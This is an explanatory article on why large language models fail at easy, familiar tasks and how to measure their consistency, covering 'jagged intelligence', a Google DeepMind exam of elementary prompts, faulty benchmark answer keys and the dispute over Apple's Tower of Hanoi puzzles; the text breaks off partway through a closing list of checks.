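# Why AI models that solve hard problems still fail at familiar, easy tasks, and how to measure their consistency

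## What does it mean to be unreliable at a familiar task?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text, such as a document or conversation, by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The strongest models can do mathematics that few people can do, but they also make mistakes on questions that most people find trivial. The same model may answer such a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

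In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They recommended walking. An April 2026 Indian Express article covering both stories called Weeraman's question "essentially a trick question", which it is. But models also fail at plainer tasks, such as counting, comparing two numbers and reading a simple picture.

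A familiar task is a kind of task with many worked examples in public text or images, even if nobody has posed the exact question before. Adding two-digit numbers is a familiar task. Easy tasks are often familiar, but some are not. Anyone who can spell can count the letter r in "barrier", but people seldom write such counts down, so a model's training text may contain very few of them.

### How a model learns, and how it answers

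In the first stage of building a model, a training program takes a stretch of existing text, hides what comes next and has the model assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Tokens are short words or pieces of longer ones. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay for The Yale Review. After the words "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the model should give "grapes" or "apocalypse" a very low probability and "deserved" or "expected" a much higher one. The program compares the model's probabilities with the word that followed in the text. An algorithm called back-propagation then works out which of the model's internal numbers, called weights, to change and by how much, so that the model gives that word a higher probability next time. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about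 175 billion weights, and later models probably have many more.

Nothing in this stage checks whether a sentence is true or a sum is right. If 48 + 37 = 85 appears in the training text more often than 48 + 37 = 75, the updates make 85 the more likely answer, and the model gets no other correction.

Later stages of training reward good answers more directly. Human workers compare several replies to the same prompt and pick the best, and developers use those choices for further training. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer, which costs less than human review. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model works through thousands of problems, and the updates make the methods that led to correct answers more probable, but they don't add a rule that forbids wrong answers.

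A trained model's weights stay fixed while it answers a question. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each pick. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, while at higher settings it sometimes picks a less likely one. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, which can take thousands of picks. Each pick depends on all the text before it, so an early mistake can carry through to the answer unless the model later corrects it.

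### Nine right answers out of ten

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times to add 48 and 37, each time in a fresh conversation so that no attempt can influence another. The sum is the item, meaning one test question with one checkable answer, and each attempt is a run. Nine runs give 85 and one gives 75.

The model has the *capability*, meaning that it can solve the item at all. For a sum, one correct run is enough to show this, but a yes-or-no question needs more runs because a random guess would be right half the time. *Reliability* is how often the model gives the correct answer, which is about nine times in ten on this item, judging by the ten runs. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. A pupil checking one line of homework will probably be fine, but a company that runs a million such sums through the model should expect around 100,000 wrong results.

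*Consistency* is how far a model's answers agree with one another, whether or not they are right. A second model that gave 75 in all ten runs would be more consistent than the first, but always wrong. Consistency also depends on the model's settings. Suppose the first model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 85, the correct answer, and 0.1 to 75, and that each answer is a single token. At temperature zero, it would give 85 every time. If the probabilities were reversed, it would give 75 every time, and we would no longer see the one correct answer in ten that showed it could do the task.

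Repeating a question word for word tests only part of reliability. The sum 48 + 37 can also be written as 37 + 48 or put as a story about 48 apples and 37 pears. A model might get the bare sum right in all ten runs and the story wrong in all ten, and rerunning the bare sum would not reveal the failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of elementary tasks from Google, therefore counts a model as reliable only if it succeeds both across repeated runs and across closely related versions of a question.

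The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and it is too low for sums this small. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on tasks that behavioural economists use to make people exert effort in experiments. It reports 100% accuracy at adding three small numbers, but weak performance on tasks that need visual search, such as counting zeros, which the economists had regarded as less demanding. People's sense of what is hard was a poor guide to which tasks the models would get wrong.

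### Three meanings of "it is in the training data"

When a model makes a silly mistake, people often say it must have seen the task thousands of times. This can mean three different things.

"Familiar" can mean that the exact question and its answer were in the training text. The model may then answer correctly by recall. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on problems published afterwards. She takes the drop as a strong sign that the older problems were in its training data.

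A task can be familiar because its *type of item* appeared in the training text, as school word problems do in textbooks and on websites. It can also be familiar because the training text contained what a learner needs for the *underlying skill*, such as adding correctly and ignoring irrelevant details. One of Mitchell's examples shows the difference between these two senses. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". How many does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the five kiwis doesn't matter. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks like this to problems from a well-known test, several models did much worse. They failed to ignore a detail, even though this type of problem is very common.

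Mitchell defines contamination as the leaking of test material into training, including a benchmark's own items "or very similar kinds of questions", so the definition covers both of the first two meanings. Separating them is useful for judging familiar tasks. A wrong answer to a question that appeared word for word in training suggests that the model did not reliably learn even that one answer. If the question is new but of a common type, the model has failed to apply a pattern to it. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions of everyday kinds, so the failures they found are most naturally read as the second kind.

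Outsiders can seldom check which case they are looking at, because developers publish little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. California and the European Union now require summaries of training data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*), but compliance has been uneven. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no EU-required summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. It gave passing grades to four of the five summaries that other developers had published, most of them for openly released models.

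Even full compliance with California's law would reveal little about whether a model was trained on a given test question. The law calls for high-level summaries and does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). For most leading models, then, we can only infer that a task is familiar. That inference is very safe for two-digit addition, which is all over the public web, but much weaker for any particular test question.

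### "Jagged frontier" and "jagged intelligence"

The usual word for this mixture of strength and weakness is "jagged". It comes from a September 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and eight colleagues, which described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem similarly difficult but are beyond its abilities. In *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, co-author Ethan Mollick compared the model's abilities to an invisible fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. A sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words seem about equally hard to write, but GPT-4 wrote good sonnets and kept missing the 50-word target. Mollick attributed this to the model working in tokens instead of words.

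The paper studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that on product-development tasks, those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% better (Mollick's post had put the gain in quality at 40%). On a brand-strategy case, however, consultants without AI reached the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also had the introduction. The model had handled the figures properly but missed a clue in the interview notes, and many consultants accepted its conclusion.

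Mollick says the team chose this second task so that the AI would get it wrong, and that finding one took some effort. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks exist and that skilled professionals can fail to spot them, but not how common they are.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, proposed the term "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024 to describe the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best models can solve complex mathematics but stumble over "very dumb problems". The examples in his post, *Jagged Intelligence*, include a model that compared 9.11 and 9.9 incorrectly, one that counted two r's in "barrier" instead of three, and image models that can name thousands of species of dogs and flowers but cannot tell whether two circles overlap. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it. Garson O'Toole (2026),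 who described the exchange on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, thinks the paper probably inspired the phrase.

The two phrases came from different concerns. Dell'Acqua and colleagues were asking which parts of a job a person can safely hand over to a model. Karpathy was comparing models with humans, whose abilities, he wrote, are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. He thought the flaws were "not fundamental" and blamed them mainly on a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", by which he seems to mean a model's knowledge of what it can and cannot do. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* adds that models "spike" in ability near subjects where a program can check the answers, because training can reward correct ones.

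Mitchell describes the same problem as Karpathy but is more pessimistic, and disagrees with him about whether more work of the present kind will fix it. She stresses inconsistency as much as unevenness: a model can answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with an equivalent one, and is poor at judging when to be unsure. She writes that these failures are "arguably" due to intrinsic limits of language models, and cites Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, for the view that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

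People are also uneven across tasks, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) define jaggedness against a human baseline in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The more the results vary from task to task, the more jagged the model is. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, which is a smaller gap. Two tasks are only an illustration, but this one fits Karpathy's optimism better than Mitchell's doubts.

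Jaggedness in this sense is different from unreliability. A model whose scores were equally far above the human average on every task would have no jaggedness, yet it could fail one run in ten on each task. Another model might always be right about algebra and always wrong about overlapping circles, which would make it very jagged but perfectly predictable. Users have trouble when a model is both jagged and unreliable, and a good average score doesn't show them where it will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a paper in economic theory, calls such errors "local" and "opaque", meaning that a model can give a crisp, correct answer to one prompt and then make a plausible, confident error on a prompt that looks much the same.

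Finding out how often models fail at familiar tasks requires counting both right and wrong answers. Collections of amusing failures can't provide that rate because people rarely post the sums a model gets right. A second question is why the failures happen. A wrong answer may come from an unlucky choice of token, a gap in training or a misread picture, and some answers are marked wrong because of errors in the test's own key. A third question is how to establish that a model can be trusted to add, and not just that it is able to.

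## How often do leading models fail at easy tasks?

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind published results from Humanity's First Exam, a test of 544 short prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. (The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.) The five leading models answered correctly in 96 to 98% of single runs. The researchers, Kelly and colleagues, also scored the models on groups of four related prompts, giving credit only if every answer was right on repeated runs. The five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

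The team picked questions that models had already got wrong, so neither figure is a failure rate for everyday use. Their meaning depends on how the team chose those questions and scored the answers.

### How the team wrote the questions

When a new model is released, users of X and Reddit often post its silliest mistakes. Kelly and colleagues started by collecting the most widely shared of these posts. The mistakes fell into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. The team left out image generation because they wanted text answers they could grade objectively.

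The team drew on social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams for a pilot set of 500 prompts, which showed that five areas were too few. Many prompts needed several skills at once, so a wrong answer didn't show which one the model lacked. The team then labelled and grouped the pilot prompts and identified 23 narrower skills.

It then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. Each seed had to test only one skill and pass three yes-or-no checks, which Kelly and colleagues call the virality criteria. The task and the mistake had to be easy to explain, people had to be able to solve the task by common sense or by looking, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to seem absurd given what else the model can do. The name fits because a question that meets all three is the sort people would post.

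The last requirement was that models had sometimes answered the question wrong. In May and June 2026, the team ran each candidate question four times on each of five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One wrong answer in those 20 runs was enough for a question to qualify.

This left 321 seeds, fewer than half of which reached the final exam. People also had to be able to answer them, and Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that at least three of four human raters answered each final seed correctly. The team gave every seed three companions, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. A seed and its companions form a family, and the exam has 136 families covering 20 of the 23 skills.

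One published prompt includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to say how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another includes a picture of a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. The answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue". Several models from different developers failed these prompts.

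Neither prompt needs more than counting, colours and the alphabet, but the neon sign takes more steps than it seems to. A person has to find the words, count to the third letter of each, see its colour and keep the colours in order, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Kelly and colleagues list this prompt under colour identification, but a model could see every colour correctly and still fail because it picked the second letter of one word, so the prompts follow the rule of one skill each only roughly. The mug question has a different weakness, because its answer depends on which mugs count as being at the front. A disagreement about that would be a fault in the test, not the model.

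More than half of the exam uses images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 79 families (316 prompts) with images and 57 families (228 prompts) with text alone. Of the text families, eight test whether a model can follow a rule for manipulating symbols while ignoring what they mean, and 13 test whether it can obey an instruction that goes against its usual way of answering. Only three test general arithmetic, probably because the panel models got most sums like 48 + 37 right every time. The exam therefore provides little evidence about how reliably models do such sums.

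### Right once and right every time

According to Faisal, each model answered every prompt six times, for a total of 3,264 answers per model. The models had no web search, could not run code and received no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer normally places before a conversation). Kelly and colleagues asked only single questions, without tools, so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it.

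The simplest score is pass@1, the average share of single runs that are correct. Family pass@4 is much more lenient and shows how many families a model solves at least once in four attempts. The strict score, family pass^4, requires a model to be right in four runs on each of a family's four prompts, so the model fails the family if any of the 16 answers is wrong. Six runs per prompt are enough to estimate how often four would all succeed.

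OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both pass@1 and the strict score. Faisal gives its pass@1 as 97.8%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 97.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 96.8%. On the strict score, Astra reached 92.4%, while Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, was the lowest of the top five at 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was outside that group at 73.7%. The top five were within about two percentage points of each other on pass@1 but 12 points apart on the strict score.

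Part of that difference could be chance, because 136 families is a fairly small sample. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of four or five points either way for Astra and about seven for Carbon. Astra's lead over Carbon is therefore probably real, but a lead of two or three points could easily be chance.

Each of the top five models solved every family at least once. The weakest model got every attempt right in only 18.6% of families, yet it solved at least 98.5% of them on some attempt. Kelly and colleagues asked whether models fail elementary tasks because they lack the capability or because they use it inconsistently, and these results strongly suggest inconsistency.

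The capability scores may slightly overstate what the models can do, because a model only has to be right at least once. Suppose a model can see that three, four or five mugs have no steam, but can't count them and guesses among those three numbers. It has a one in three chance of being right on each run, and about an 80% chance of being right at least once in four runs. Some of the near-perfect capability scores probably include lucky guesses like this, especially among the weaker models.

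Astra's two scores also show how its mistakes were distributed. A pass@1 of 97.8% means that about 72 of its 3,264 answers were wrong. If every answer had been equally likely to be wrong, Astra would have answered every question correctly in only about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, so most of the errors must have been concentrated in a small number of families. That is better for users than evenly spread errors, if they can tell which questions are likely to cause trouble. The criteria for the seeds suggest that they often can't, because every question in the exam is one that a person would expect a leading model to get right.

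Rojas points out that a model with a pass@1 of 96 to 98% can still fail most of the time on a job with many steps. This follows if each step is as hard as an average exam prompt and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of finishing without an error then falls below one half at 17 steps for a model that gets 96% of steps right, and at 35 steps for one that gets 98% right. But the exam's prompts are harder for models than most steps in most jobs, and the bunching of Astra's errors shows that they aren't random. A model could therefore get through a much longer job if it handles every step well, but could fail nearly every time if the job includes a kind of step it usually gets wrong.

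### Most of the errors are in seeing

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. According to Rojas, the two largest groups are misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting distinct objects (23%). Other perception errors make up the rest of the 73%, or 19% of all wrong answers.

Prompts with images make up 58% of the exam, which explains some of their share of the errors but not all. If they produced at least 73% of the errors, a model was about twice as likely to get an image prompt wrong as a text prompt. The 73% probably pools the answers of all 18 models, in which case it mostly describes the weaker ones, because they made most of the mistakes. Astra's few errors could be divided differently between image and text prompts.

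Kelly and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model may write before it answers, helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This is what one would expect if the errors arise when the model first processes the image. A model applying a rule to a string of letters can write down each intermediate result and check it against the original string. But when a model has miscounted five mugs as four, a longer chain of reasoning usually starts from the same wrong count.

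The ban on code may matter here too, because some chatbots can run a program that crops and enlarges part of a picture before they answer. Someone using one of those might see fewer such mistakes than occurred on the exam.

Reading analog clocks is another familiar visual task that models have trouble with. ClockBench tests whether models can read the time from pictures of clocks. The best model got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Reading a clock requires telling the two hands apart, judging where each is pointing and combining the two readings. Someone who confuses the hands at ten past three will read about a quarter past two. Judging where a hand points involves position and direction, the same kind of judgement that caused the largest group of errors in Google's exam.

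The AI Index came out in the spring of 2026, before the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models, so the leading models may well score much higher than 50.1% on reading clocks by now. Still, in early 2026, one of the best models in the world misread about half the clocks in a test that people mostly passed.

### What the scores mean for everyday questions

Google's exam included only questions that at least one of the panel models had failed, so the best chatbot's error rate of 2% and its unreliability on 8% of questions don't apply to easy questions in general. If models get a question right 97% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 runs is about 46%, so nearly half of such questions would have got through. At 99.99%, the chance is about 0.2%. The filter therefore removed almost all the questions that models answer very dependably, and those may be most of what people ask them.

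As a hypothetical example, say a user asks 1,000 simple questions, and only 50 are of a kind that models sometimes get wrong. If a model is right 97% of the time on those 50 and always right on the other 950, its overall error rate is 0.15%. A test built from the 50 alone would give an error rate of 3%, which is 20 times as high. Converting the exam's scores into an error rate for everyday use would require knowing what share of everyday questions would have passed the filter.

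The exam could also understate how often models fail in real use. Its prompts are short and self-contained, and each is meant to test one skill. Real requests are often longer and vaguer, and may need several skills at once.

The choice of panel may also have affected the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had two models on it, and OpenAI had one. Since a single failure was enough to admit a question, the exam had more chances to include weak points of Gemini and Claude models. If newer models share some weak points with their predecessors, this would favour OpenAI, whose models took the first two places on pass@1, though the effect may be small. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that none of Google's own models came first, which makes it hard to suspect Google of tilting the exam towards itself.

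Questions for future editions will probably be selected in the same way. In Kelly (2026), *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google announced the exam together with a public competition on Kaggle, its platform for data-science contests. Entrants submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, and the best of these should help shape later versions. That will keep the exam difficult, but it also means scores from different versions won't be comparable. If the top score fell from 92% to 80% after an exam update, the most likely reason would be harder questions.

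The questions were new, so memorised answers can't explain the scores. Google keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private to prevent models from memorising them later. Models may learn the answers to the 112 public prompts over time, as copies spread across the web and into training data.

Faisal reports that the four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the phrase "easy for humans" suggests. The top five models scored higher, at 96 to 98%, though their figure covers all the prompts and the raters' covers only the seeds. So on single attempts these models are not worse than people at this exam, although they were worse at reading clocks. The models are not perfectly consistent, but there is no sign that people would be either.

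If the 90.8% refers to the seeds in the final exam, about 9% of the raters' answers to those seeds were wrong. The team required at least three correct answers out of four for each seed, so one rater in four must have disagreed with the official answer on about 37% of these supposedly trivial questions. Most of those raters were probably careless. But some may have read an ambiguous question in a sensible way that its writer had not thought of, and a model that did the same would have been marked wrong.

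## How many apparent failures are mistakes in the test?

Some answer keys are wrong, and some questions have more than one sensible answer. These faults barely matter on a hard test, where models make many mistakes of their own. If 30 questions on a 1,000-question test are faulty, a model that gets 60% of the sound questions right makes 388 mistakes on the rest of those, and the faulty questions add at most 30 more. A model that gets 99% of the sound questions right makes only about ten mistakes on them, so the faulty questions could account for about three-quarters of its lost marks.

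A perfect model would score about 97% on this test. Testers could allow for this ceiling if they knew where it was, but usually they don't. Suppose a model scores 96%. If 3% of the questions are faulty, it got about 99% of the sound ones right. If only 1% are faulty, it got about 97% of the sound ones right and made three times as many real mistakes. Testers can tell these cases apart only by rechecking the questions.

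A model may still be marked correct on a faulty question, because it may guess what the writer meant. The answer key's wrong answer may also have been in its training data, in which case the model could outscore one that worked everything out correctly.

### Rechecking fifteen old tests

Developers tend to drop a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, once scores reach 90 or 95%, and many assume that the remaining errors are mostly mistakes in the answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on fifteen benchmarks, using random samples of many of the larger ones. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. If only the answer key was wrong, they corrected it, and if the question was flawed, they removed it.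 They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible.

Some of the faults are obvious on inspection. In one problem, you had 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags of cookies you have, but the answer key lists 2. In another, a farmer has ten stalls of cows but shares out new cows among "each of the twenty stalls". A geometry question refers to a curve's equations but leaves them out.

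| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Key corrected | Share of models' errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sets of very simple arithmetic problems | 442 | 21 | 3 | 89–93% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Three logic sets | 600 | 9 | 0 | 0–24% |
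| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| Three reading-comprehension sets | 750 | 193 | 16 | 77–91% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| VQA v2.0 (questions about photos) | 600 | 352 | all answers redone | not given |

Excluding the photo questions, the team removed about 10% of the questions it checked. The logic sets had almost no errors because computer programs had generated them. The reading sets had many, partly because many of their questions have more acceptable answers than anyone could list. One reading set also includes deliberately unanswerable questions, some of which are nonsense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

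GSM8K is the best known of these tests. Vendrow and colleagues say in their introduction that 5% of it is faulty, but their count of 27 out of 300 is 9%. Cleaning the set lowered the average number of errors per model only from 10.1 to 5.2, so models must have given the expected answer to most of the faulty questions. The calculation behind the 97% ceiling therefore gives a worst case. On SVAMP, a similar number of faulty questions accounted for most of the errors, which fell from 18.8 per model to 4.3 after cleaning.

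The team points out that the method misses questions where every model agreed with a wrong answer key, because nobody reviewed them. The real number of faulty questions may therefore be higher.

### The mistakes that were left

Every model still made mistakes on the cleaned tests. The team tested 24 models and settings in January 2025, and each got at least one of the remaining 274 GSM8K questions wrong. OpenAI's o1, set to high reasoning effort, did best overall, with 13 mistakes on 2,752 text questions, or about one in 200. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 39, of which 21 were in high-school mathematics. Developers have since replaced all these models several times, so these counts don't indicate how a current model would score.

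Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". They had to say whether "it" referred to the pen or the coffee. The correct answer is the coffee, since a pen is supposed to be full of ink.

By reading the models' reasoning, the team also found two kinds of question that particular models repeatedly got wrong. It then generated more questions of each kind to see whether the mistakes would recur. In the first kind, the model must say which of two events in a passage happened second. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered with the first event more than 85% of the time. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that the Russians had blocked Azov before the Treaty of Constantinople, but still gave the blockade as its answer. Other models had no trouble with these questions.

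The second pattern affected the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A school has 67 classrooms of 66 pupils and buses with six seats, so it needs 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737 buses. The model did the division correctly, wrote that there is no such thing as a fraction of a bus, and rounded 737 up to 738. It made this mistake in 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors. School problems about buses often need rounding up, so the model may have applied that common step where it didn't belong, but the team didn't test this explanation.

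These errors are much better evidence of unreliability than a score of 95% on the original tests, because a person has checked each one. But the sets are small, and some have only about 100 questions. A model with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 questions.

### Apple's puzzles

Even if its answer key has no errors, a test can mislead if it asks for an answer too long to write out or sets a puzzle that has no solution. Both complaints came up in 2025 in a dispute over a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper gave models four kinds of puzzle and made each kind steadily larger.

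The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, and the first holds a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution, a standard programming exercise, is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest to the third peg, then move the others on top of it. Solving the puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

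The models had to write out every move, and a program checked that each move was legal and that the last one finished the puzzle. A solution didn't have to be the shortest. The team collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, mainly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without long reasoning. Each answer could use up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. As the reasoning models approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

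The length of a solution didn't predict which puzzles the models would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Hanoi with five disks, but it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. In that puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. The researchers had no access to the training data and didn't test this. The puzzles also differ in other ways, such as that a simple rule gives the next move in Hanoi, while River Crossing requires choosing who crosses and checking that no one breaks the rule about agents.

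### Too long to write out, or impossible to solve

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the failures came from the test. Claude Opus wrote most of it. The strongest objection concerned River Crossing. Apple's team had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution. A model would have scored zero on these even if it correctly answered that they were unsolvable.

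Lawsen's second objection was that the larger solutions were too long for a model to write out. At roughly ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not 13. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. But Lawsen's own figures show that length can't explain all the failures, because most models had collapsed before nine disks, when the full solution would have taken about 5,000 tokens or fewer. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have.

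Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. They did very well, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. This shows that the models could produce the right method, but not that they could carry it out, which is what Apple had tested. Someone who relies on a model to follow a long procedure needs to know whether it can do both.

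In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but defended the rest. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space for its output. River Crossing performance had mostly collapsed at three pairs, a size that is solvable. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes random token selection, to test whether unlucky selections had caused the failures. At that setting the model collapsed at eight disks, whereas with the usual random selection it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, so randomness had been helping slightly.

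### What later reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. To avoid the length limit, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request where the last one ended. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length limit doesn't explain those failures.

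The River Crossing results were very different. When the team used only solvable puzzles, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which can take nearly 200 crossings. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without separating anyone from their agent. With three seats, there is no such easy pattern. The results also count against at least the simplest form of Apple's suggestion about rare puzzles, because Gemini did better with 100 pairs than with four, even though written solutions for 100 pairs must be much rarer.

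Models may have failed at Hanoi despite knowing the method because small errors add up over many moves. If errors were independent and a model got each move right 99.9% of the time, it would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Its success rate would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) developed a more careful version of this idea in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They asked Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle and gave them an explicit rule for every move. They also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still fell steeply as *c* grew. They attribute this to slight errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some earlier tokens than others. In their model, these errors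 build up along the text until they are large enough to produce a wrong token.

Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, *r*, and the other is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. If that second number is two, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*r* × *c*²)).

With *r* at one in 10,000, for example, accuracy would be 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. Raju and Netrapalli found that this kind of curve, flat at first and then steep, fits the results better than one that assumes an equal and independent chance of error at each step. It also fitted list reversal, multiplication and several other tasks. It didn't fit ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro at all, because the model's accuracy varied erratically as the numbers got longer. The curve fitted once they made the model use one fixed digit-by-digit method, and they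 think it had been switching between methods. The good fit shows that a sudden collapse in accuracy needn't mean that a model has stopped reasoning, though it doesn't prove that attention is the cause.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, and report that accuracy often dropped by more than 50% beyond a certain size. They argue that a model following a real method would get worse gradually, so they take abrupt drops as a sign of "brittle, heuristic reasoning strategies". But the paper also points out that a constant error rate per move produces a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, so the drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right. It does suggest that some leading models of that generation, which came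 before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, still struggled with long puzzles when they had no tools.

The critics were right about the impossible crossings and the longest Hanoi puzzles, and Apple was right that models failed at Hanoi well within their limits. Apple's evidence is much weaker for its broader claim that the models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". A person who knows the method could easily lose their place in 255 moves, and few would conclude from that mistake that the person can't reason.

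### Checking the test first

Four checks would have caught most of the faults described here. They are worth making before anyone counts a wrong answer against a model.

- Someone other than the writer should solve the question and get the answer in the key. For a puzzle, a program should confirm that a solution exists.
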